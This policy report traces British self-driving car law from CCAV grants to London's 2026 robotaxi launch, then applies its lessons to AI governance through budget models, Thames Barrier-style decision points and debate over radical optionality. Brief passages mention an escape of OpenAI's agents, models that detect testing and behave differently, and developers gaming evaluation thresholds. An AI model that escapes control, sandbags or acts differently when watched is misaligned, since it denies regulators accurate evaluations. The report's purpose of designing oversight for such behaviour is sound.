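The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) began with research grants and a code of practice for testing cars on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. The government announced £19 million for three projects in 2014, then set aside £20 million of the 2015 Budget's £100 million for "intelligent mobility", according to ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership. The total later passed £250 million, which companies matched (Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV)*). In 2022 CCAV offered up to £41.5 million in two funding streams, one for mass transit (Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Deployment*).

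The 2021 aim came from the Budget of November 2017, in which the government also promised to let companies test cars without a safety operator (Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills noted that, in the same Budget, the government valued the future industry at £28 billion to the British economy. A booklet about CCAV forecast a British market of £52–62 billion by 2035. According to an article in The Conversation at the time, state-backed projects were unlikely to make much impact, since Silicon Valley was leading and there was no public evidence that Britain was ahead.

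### Four years of legal review

British traffic law assumes that every car has a driver whom the police can prosecute. In 2018 CCAV asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to work out what should replace that assumption. The commissions published three consultation papers, held more than 350 meetings and received 404 written responses. They made 75 recommendations in their final report, published in January 2022.

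The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of that report, explains why they wanted to distinguish sharply between helping a driver and replacing one. People are bad at watching a machine that usually works. Once their attention wanders, they can't react in time, so it is unfair to blame them for missing a hazard. The commissions therefore proposed that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe with nobody monitoring it. The car could still prompt the person in the driving seat to take over, but it would have to give a clear signal and enough time, perhaps ten seconds, and reduce the danger if the person did not respond.

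The hardest question was how safe the cars should be. Some respondents would have accepted cars only 5–10% safer than human drivers, because these would save lives at once and improve with use. Others thought the public would not tolerate a machine that killed people the way bad drivers do. They also argued that cars could be safer on average but more dangerous to particular groups, such as cyclists. The commissions called this essentially a political question and left it to ministers.

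### What the 2024 Act settled

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024. Suppose that a car drives itself through a red light and injures a cyclist. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) set out who would answer for what:

- The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is not criminally liable for how the car drove, but must still arrange insurance, check seatbelts and take over when the car asks.
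- The company that put the car forward for approval, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the way it drives. A regulator can fine the company or order it to fix the problem, and can suspend the car's authorisation.
- If the car needs nobody in charge, a licensed operator must oversee it, maintain it and insure it.

The cyclist would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim directly.

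The 2024 Act also created criminal offences for companies that hide or misstate safety information. Separate inspectors can investigate serious incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. Aviation has long used this approach, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. The inspectors' recommendations are not binding.

Parliament left most of the detail to ministers. Only the general provisions took effect on the day the Act passed (Shakespeare Martineau, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes ministers' progress up to late July.

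| Subject | What the Act settled | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | At least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | Consultation on draft principles until September 9 |
| Authorisation | The transport secretary decides whether a car can drive itself safely and legally | Detailed rules due in 2027; no authorisations until the safety principles take effect |
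| Passenger services | Operators can apply for a special permit | In force since May 15 |
| Incident investigation | Inspectors who do not assign blame | Due to start in late 2027 |
| Marketing | Only approved cars may be sold as "self-driving" | Rules start on January 7, 2027 |

### London's first service

In June 2025 the government decided to bring commercial pilots forward by a year, ahead of the full system in late 2027, according to Jones Day (2026). It did this by bringing the part of the Act on passenger permits into force early. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the scheme would help companies carry paying passengers without a safety driver from spring 2026.

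Applications for the pilot scheme opened on May 22. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) explains that a company needs an order exempting its cars from old rules, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. Ministers must also list the cars as self-driving under the 2018 Act, and a taxi service needs a passenger permit as well. Operators must give initial notice of the most urgent safety problems within 24 hours.

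The ride-hailing company Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, used none of this when they launched their service with 12 cars on September 3. They licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which legally need a driver who stays responsible for the whole journey, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Their drivers therefore have to watch a machine that usually works, a job the Law Commissions thought people do badly. At launch, nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process, and as of November 1 the rides still had licensed drivers, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

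Part of the delay arises because national ministers, who grant the permits, need the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to do so in London. TfL promised guidance on how it would decide but in October had still given no date for it, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) also blames infighting at TfL, city politics and the limits of the technology.

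TfL has reasons to be careful. The committee heard that hesitant cars could worsen congestion, and that companies had no convincing plan for a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted. The committee was also not persuaded that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets. But the Act had given local authorities a veto two years earlier, so TfL had enough time to write its criteria.

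### What the early start achieved

The grants did not give Britain the lead that ministers wanted. The Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) notes that driverless taxis already operate in several American and Chinese cities. Wayve is a British success, but in 2024 it raised more than $1 billion in a single round of private investment, over three times CCAV's £250 million. Public money may have helped train engineers and build test sites that companies still use, though it is hard to know what those companies would have done without it.

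The case for starting the legal work early is stronger. If it finishes in late 2027 as planned, it will have taken nine years from the first consultation paper in November 2018: a little over three for the review, more than two to turn the report into an Act, and three and a half to write the remaining rules. Had driverless cars been ready for British roads in 2021, the law would not have been in place, because the Law Commissions had not yet reported. The forecast was at least five years too early, and the government needed all of that extra time to prepare the law.

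Ministers could instead have waited for proof that the services worked. In August 2023 California let two companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Nine years of preparation starting then would have ended in 2032. A government under pressure would probably have moved faster and copied other countries' laws, but it would still have had to settle the same questions about blame, insurance and safety while companies were asking for permits.

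The early laws are also in use in the pilot scheme, which relies on the 2018 Act for its definition of self-driving and its insurance rules, and on the 2024 Act for permits. But no driverless taxi is operating under them on London's streets yet, and the service that did open could have operated without either Act.

### The American alternative

The United States began with a similar plan for national legislation. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. It would have stopped states from setting their own rules on the design and performance of self-driving cars. It would also have raised the number of cars each manufacturer could sell per year without meeting existing federal standards from 2,500 to as many as 100,000. A Senate committee approved a companion bill that October, but several Democratic senators objected that it did too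 little for safety, and both bills died when that Congress ended.

US states went ahead on their own. Arizona welcomed test cars with few conditions, and in October 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix. The 2017 British forecast was therefore about right for one American suburb, which had sunny weather and wide roads. California required permits from two agencies, one for the vehicles and one for carrying passengers. From 2021, the federal road safety agency used its existing powers to require companies to report crashes.

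Americans got working services years before Britain, and their regulators learned from watching the cars in real traffic. But Americans also had to decide who was responsible after people were hurt. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service.

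California could act within weeks because it already required a permit, which it could take away. San Francisco's officials had opposed the expansion that August, but the city, unlike London, had no veto. The American approach worked tolerably well without a new federal law because states had licensed cars and drivers for a century and federal officials could already order recalls. Frontier AI has no equivalent licensing or recall system, so American officials turned to export controls in June 2026.

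### What carries over to AI

The division of responsibility is the part of the British work that transfers best to AI. Parliament was able to decide who is responsible for a self-driving car before knowing which company's technology would succeed or when. It could do something similar for AI agents by making one named company responsible for what an agent does and making it a crime to hide safety problems. Investigators who look for causes without assigning blame would also be useful after incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents, since other developers need to know what failed.

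Late rules hold back self-driving cars but not frontier AI models. A company cannot remove the driver from a British taxi until officials approve, so when they are slow, passengers wait and no unapproved car hurts anyone. If the cars are safer than human drivers, however, the delay leads to deaths they would have prevented. A company can release a frontier model in Britain without anyone's approval, so slow officials leave the public exposed to its risks. Requiring approval for the most capable models would prevent their release until officials were ready, but London's experience suggests that useful products could then wait a long time for a single missing document.

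Self-driving cars also give sceptics a reason to doubt short AI timelines. Engineers had impressive demonstrations years before they could remove the driver, because a taxi has to cope with floods, fire engines and other awkward situations almost every time. AI that replaces whole professions may face a similar delay. But a model does not have to be reliable to be dangerous. If an AI agent has a 10% chance of breaking into any one computer system and tries 20 similar ones, with independent results, the chance that it gets into at least one is

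1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

A self-driving taxi that failed nine times out of ten could not carry passengers, but a dangerous AI ability could do harm even if it failed that often. Forecasts of when AI will do a job dependably can therefore be too early even when forecasts of dangerous abilities are not.

Forecasts for self-driving cars moved later, which gave a slow legal process time to catch up, whereas many AI forecasts have recently moved earlier. If Britain started a review of AI law in January 2027 and took as long as it did over cars, the rules would be complete in 2036. Ministers started the passenger permits ahead of the rest of the law, but even those took two years from the passing of the Act. An AI law meant to help in 2027 would need its most urgent powers, such as access to models and the ability to halt a release, to take effect the day it passed, without waiting for regulations.

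## How to divide effort when the date is unknown

A government that starts work on an AI law will also want testers, crisis drills and better computer security in the meantime, and all of these draw on the same money and staff. It has to decide how to divide them between measures that work within months and institutions that take years to build.

### A simple budget model

Suppose a government spends a share s of a fixed AI budget on emergency measures, which help only if advanced AI arrives early, and the rest, 1 − s, on institutions, which help only if it arrives late. Early arrival has probability p, and success is worth the same in both cases. This model is an illustration made for this report, so its results are not estimates for any real budget.

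If f(x) is the benefit of having spent a share x on the case that actually happens, the best s is the one that maximises

p × f(s) + (1 − p) × f(1 − s)

In practice, this means moving money between the two uses until the last pound brings the same expected benefit in each. The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and the best share is s = p. With square-root returns, spending has to quadruple to double the benefit, and the best share is

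s = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Chance of early arrival (p) | Emergency share, logarithmic returns | Emergency share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 35% | 35% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 65% | 78% |

The AI Futures Project's estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A government that trusted the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would use a much lower figure, perhaps 5%. If returns grow with the square root of spending, the best split favours the likelier case more strongly than it would if returns diminished faster.

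Some mistakes about p lose much more of the expected benefit than others. If returns grow with the square root of spending and the true p is 35%, a government that splits its budget evenly loses only about 4% of the best possible expected benefit, while one that plans for a p of 65% loses about 16%. An even split is therefore a good hedge for a government unsure whether p is 35% or 65%. But if the long forecasts are right and p is 5%, an even split loses about a quarter of the benefit.

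An official who can't decide which forecast to believe can use the average. Weighting 50% and 5% equally gives a p of 27.5%, so the emergency share is about 28% with logarithmic returns and 13% with square-root returns.

The assumption that both cases matter equally affects the division of effort as much as the forecast does. If success in the early case is worth twice as much, a p of 35% gives an emergency share of 52% or 54%, depending on the assumed returns. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to put more weight on the early case. More people will probably work on these risks in future, so a late arrival will also benefit from later budgets, while governments will have to meet an early one with what they have already bought.

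### Shared spending, hiring limits and second chances

Some spending helps in both cases. An experienced tester, for example, can examine a new model next spring and train a regulator's inspectors in 2031. Suppose a pound of shared spending does a fraction c as much good in each case as a pound spent only on that case. Shared spending is better value once c is more than one half, because the same pound does good in both cases. If c is at least as large as both p and 1 − p, the whole budget should go to shared spending. With c at 65% or more, a government would therefore make the same choice whether it put p at 35% or 65%, and would not need to settle which forecast was right.

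Nobody has measured c for any real programme, and officials are tempted to describe whatever they already favour as useful in every scenario. A finance ministry could ask them what their proposed hires would do in March 2027 and in 2035. Convincing answers for both dates are a good sign that the spending is shared.

There is also a limit to how fast a government can turn money into trained staff. Suppose a testing centre has 40 technical employees and each can train one recruit a year. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per employee, the centre can spend at most $14 million on new staff in the first year. Another $50 million would buy computing power or contractors, but no more trained testers. If the centre keeps doubling its staff each year, it will have 320 people after three years. If the government waits a year before starting, the centre will have 160 on the same date.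 This limit is a reason to start early, even if the institution will do its main work much later.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a related argument in 2014 about reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He argued that work done long in advance may turn out to be useless, because people are "nearsighted" and can't yet see what will matter, but that choosing a direction, improving skills and bringing in more people are worth more when done early. Ord also pointed to tasks with "serial depth", whose steps must follow one another, so that extra people later cannot make up for a late start. On this reasoning, a ministry should recruit and train testers now, and leave detailed technical rules until it knows more about the systems it will regulate.

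The model also assumes that the government decides only once. In reality it can spend a little now and decide on the rest later. Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, and invented figures show how it works. A regulator costs £100 million, there is a 50% chance that the country will need it, and if so it prevents £300 million of harm. Building it now has an expected value of

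0.5 × £300m − £100m = £50m

Alternatively, the government spends £10 million on a draft law and a small trained team, and pays the £100 million only if a warning comes. The expected value is then

0.5 × (£300m − £100m) − £10m = £90m

The option to wait is worth £40 million if the warning always comes in time. If it comes in time in only 60% of the cases where the country needs the regulator, the advantage disappears. Below 60%, the government should build the regulator now.

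### How London plans for a rising sea

Planners in London have taken this approach since 2012 against a danger they can measure. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, shuts out storm tides from the North Sea. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for the defences, reports in its review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) that the Barrier and some 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller gates protect 1.42 million people. As the sea rises, these defences will eventually be too low, but nobody knows when. The planners' central scenario was that extreme water levels would rise 90 centimetres by 2100, and their revised worst case was 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case at once could have wasted billions of pounds, but defences built for the central scenario could have proved too low to protect London.

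Their solution is called adaptive planning. They prepared several courses of action, committed only to the steps needed soon, and put off choosing among the courses until measurements show which one London needs. Every course begins with maintaining and raising the existing walls. Later, engineers could upgrade the Barrier, build a new one further downstream, or set aside land to hold floodwater.

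Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how planners work out when to make each decision:

1. They choose indicators of the danger, such as the sea level at Southend.
2. For each indicator they set a threshold at which London will need new works.
3. They estimate the lead time for planning and building those works.
4. They use the measured rate of change to predict when the indicator will reach the threshold, then count back by the lead time. This gives the decision point.
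5. They move the decision point earlier to allow for error in the prediction.

The sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. Suppose London must finish raising a wall by the time the sea has risen another 10 centimetres, and the work takes 15 years. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea will reach that level in about 28 years, so the planners have 13 years to decide. If the rise might speed up to 5 millimetres a year, the sea could reach that level in 20 years, so a careful planner would decide within five.

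Planners can also spend a little now to keep later choices open. Ramsbottom and Reeder suggest building new walls on foundations that could carry taller ones, and reserving land for each possible barrier.

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including river flows, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. In these reviews they keep the final height required for each set of walls and change only the date by which the walls must reach it, so engineers have stable targets even when forecasts change.

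The April 2023 update, set out in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the choice of a long-term replacement for the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The replacement must still be working by 2070, but the agency wanted more time for planning and approval. For the walls downstream, it raised its estimate of planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. So the planners also revised their view of their own lead times during the plan's first decade.

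Even a decision in 2040 may be too late. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, cites a Financial Times report that senior agency officials think London could need the new barrier between 2050 and 2060. The gates have closed more often than expected, which has worn them out faster. Construction could take up to 30 years, so a barrier needed by 2060 might require a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 might have required a decision by 2020. The officials could see the problem coming because they had been recording closures and wear, but they still need ministers to choose a design and find at least £20 billion for it.

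### Two decision points for an AI institution

A testing institute such as AISI could use the same method. The two decision points below are drafts to show what one might contain.

| | Hacking ability | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What the institute measures | The share of a secret set of simulated company networks that a model breaks into without help | A developer's rate of progress compared with its own average in earlier years |
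| Threshold | 50% | Twice as fast, at two half-yearly reviews in a row |
| What has to follow | A minister decides within two weeks whether to delay the model's release, and publishes the reasons | A minister decides within 60 days whether to place evaluators inside the company, and publishes the reasons |
| What has to exist beforehand | A law that allows a delay, with review by a court | Trained and vetted evaluators with a legal right of entry |
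| If no model or company reaches the threshold | A review by December 31, 2028 | A review by December 31, 2028 |

Under both drafts, the minister must make a decision but may decide to do nothing, as long as the public is told why. The 2028 review allows for slow AI progress, in which case the government could move some emergency staff to other work. It also allows for the indicator no longer measuring anything useful.

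The threshold has to be lower when the response takes longer. Suppose ministers consider a success rate of 80% dangerous, and the rate has been doubling every four months. If they need eight months to arrange a delay, they have to decide when the rate reaches 20%. If the law were already in place and they needed only two weeks, they could wait until the rate passed 70%. The draft's 50% threshold includes a margin for error, like the one in the Thames plan.

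AI indicators are much harder to read than a tide gauge. Southend has sea-level records going back more than a century, all in the same unit. AI tests become too easy within a few years, and testers have to replace them, which interrupts the record. A model's score can also jump when somebody improves its scaffolding, without any change to the model.

Companies can also influence the result. A developer that knows the threshold has a reason to score just below it, and it can keep its strongest model for internal use, where the institute may never see it. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. A partial remedy is to specify in the decision point that a company's refusal to allow testing counts as reaching the threshold.

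Simple proxies for an AI model's ability, such as training cost, go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to a regulator that can update them.

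Research speed is the harder of the two drafts to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls exactly on the draft threshold, and the range METR considered plausible extends well above and below it. Requiring two reviews in a row reduces false alarms but adds a six-month delay, which is a long time if the speed-up is real. The Thames planners have the same problem with some of their indicators. Their data show river flows rising, but flows vary so much from year to year that the agency can't tell whether the rise will last. The planners, however, have time to collect another ten years of data.

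### Build capacity first or set limits now?

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, offer the fullest argument for building capacity before making rules, a strategy they call "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions: within ten years, AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did; nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it; AI's military uses mean it will eventually need some government oversight; and the capacity for that oversight takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well.

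Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals deal with information and people. Companies would report confidentially to government on safety tests and security, independent auditors would check them, and the law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. Governments would test more models, pay experts better and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock argue that none of this would slow innovation much. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

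The "radical" part is that they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this capacity. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. A £100 million measure would have to produce a benefit of £2 trillion when it works for that to be true. A single testing laboratory would rarely achieve so much. Suppose a laboratory with the same cost and odds would, if it works, reduce the chance of a £100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is then £5 billion, or 50 times its cost. That would still be an excellent investment, so the argument for spending much more holds even with this smaller benefit.

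The test is much weaker as a guide to setting priorities, because almost any measure would pass it. A minister can't use it to decide which of 20 worthwhile projects should get the few available experts or the next slot in Parliament's timetable. Expert staff and parliamentary time are the real limits on AI institutions, and a bigger budget relaxes them only slowly.

People who want immediate binding limits worry that governments will keep their options open until it is too late to use them, for example because someone has already stolen a model's weights. The British MPs who want a power to halt deployment broadly make this argument, as do the American campaigners who want binding federal standards. A stricter proposal would make companies prove that a system is safe before they build or sell it, as drug makers must for a new medicine.

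Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard to undo. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They add that AI research would continue in authoritarian states, and that capable AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a war. In April 2026 they also thought the most sweeping ideas, such as a treaty banning frontier development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

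Winter and Bullock's warning about prediction is convincing for detailed rules on how to build or train a model. It matters less for a power to delay a release, since a legislature can grant that without knowing what future models will look like. Their point about lead times is also a reason not to leave such a power until later. If a law takes two years to pass, testers who discover a dangerous model before then can only report it. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. Parliament could pass a power to delay releases now on the condition that ministers could use it only once a model reached a set threshold. That would give the supporters of limits most of what they want without restricting any existing model below the threshold.

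The larger risk is abuse, and Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its critics or entrench itself. They expect elected legislatures to supervise the agencies they want to strengthen. Another danger is that a government can build expertise and then ignore it, as CAISI's year shows. More testers will not help if officials can suppress their findings, so the testers' right to publish, or at least to report directly to the legislature, should be among the first things put into law.

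### If AI arrives very soon, or spreads slowly

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, published by the AI Futures Project, guest author Nick Marsh recommends that the US government learn what is happening inside AI companies and prepare for an agreement with China to slow development. Most of the project's staff tentatively agree with these priorities, though they are not its official position. To learn what the companies are doing, Marsh proposes a small joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, with its own expert staff and the power to summon company leaders. To prepare for an agreement, Marsh would have the government start a register of where the world's AI chips are and who owns them, and develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

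An agreement needs such tools because neither side would trust the other's promises. Marsh expects checking to become harder each year, as the world accumulates chips and China makes more of its own. Waiting therefore makes a deal less feasible, so even a government that only might want one later has a reason to begin the register now.

But some of this would come too late on the project's own forecast. Fitting the equipment would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, and nobody has begun to train them. A two-year committee set up in January 2027 would finish in January 2029, so it would have to publish its findings as it went. The register could start much sooner, because American intelligence agencies could find many large data centres without anyone's cooperation and officials could use existing powers to collect information at home.

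Marsh admits that bringing more experts into government could make bad regulation or a grab for control of the industry more likely, but considers this a minor drawback. Officials used export controls in June 2026 without much expert advice, so a shortage of experts does not seem to be much of a safeguard.

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology and move cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. It recommends resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks, through stronger computer defences, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. It opposes trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, because a failure there could affect everyone.

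Much of their list matches Winter and Bullock's, although the two pairs expect different futures. This overlap is good evidence that these measures count as shared spending. The two pairs disagree about open-weight models. If AI remains an ordinary technology, wide access helps defenders and stops a few companies from becoming too powerful. If a model could cause a catastrophe, wide access makes the model impossible to contain. A government can't split its budget between these positions, because a developer either publishes the weights or does not. An unsure government can ask for a delay before publication, which is one of the few choices here that it can reverse.

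Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for restraint. Winter and Bullock summarise his position as "permissionless innovation", meaning that companies should be free to develop AI while government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The strongest point in its favour is that the harms of regulation are easy to overlook, because people notice an accident that a rule failed to prevent more readily than a medicine or cheaper service that a company never developed. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules on nuclear power probably caused many deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use. They answer that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, so the argument for restraint depends on AI never becoming that dangerous.

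Restraint in lawmaking also does not guarantee restraint in a crisis. Winter and Bullock warned in April 2026 that an unprepared government might regulate harshly and incompetently once it became alarmed. Two months later the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Bullock (2026) suggests that if public demand for regulation surges, companies may come to prefer a government able to regulate in a "competent, targeted manner". A supporter of Thierer's view could reply that a stronger agency would intervene more often. Both may be right, in which case the choice is between fewer, clumsier interventions and more frequent, better-informed ones. Because AI can go badly wrong within days, the better-informed government looks like the smaller risk, as long as courts can review what it does.

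### Starting the slowest step first

Mosca's test for encryption is whether preparation will finish in time, and a government can apply the same test to each AI measure. The lead times below are rough and assume that work starts in January 2027.

| Measure | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| A written list of who calls whom, and a first drill | 3 months | April 2027 |
| More testers at an existing institute | 6 to 12 months | July 2027 to January 2028 |
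| A legal power to delay a release | 2 years | January 2029 |
| A new regulator with trained staff | 4 years | January 2031 |

The last two measures could easily come too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, but both would probably be ready years before they are needed if the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is right.

Neither forecast justifies postponing the call list or the drill, which cost almost nothing, and a short forecast does not justify dropping the regulator. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues that society may spend too little on the possibility that AI comes soon, even if it is unlikely, because there will be no time to deal with it later. That supports hiring testers before writing detailed rules. But a year's delay in starting the law cannot be made up later either, and drafting a bill takes a handful of lawyers who would not otherwise be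 testing models. The two kinds of work compete for money far more than for people, and at this stage neither needs much money.

A government can also save time by hiring staff for its regulator while it passes the law. If each step takes two years, doing both at once gives it a regulator in two years instead of four. It can recruit the regulator's first inspectors into its testing institute while the bill is still in Parliament. They would be examining new models within months, and the government would still have them as testers if the bill failed.
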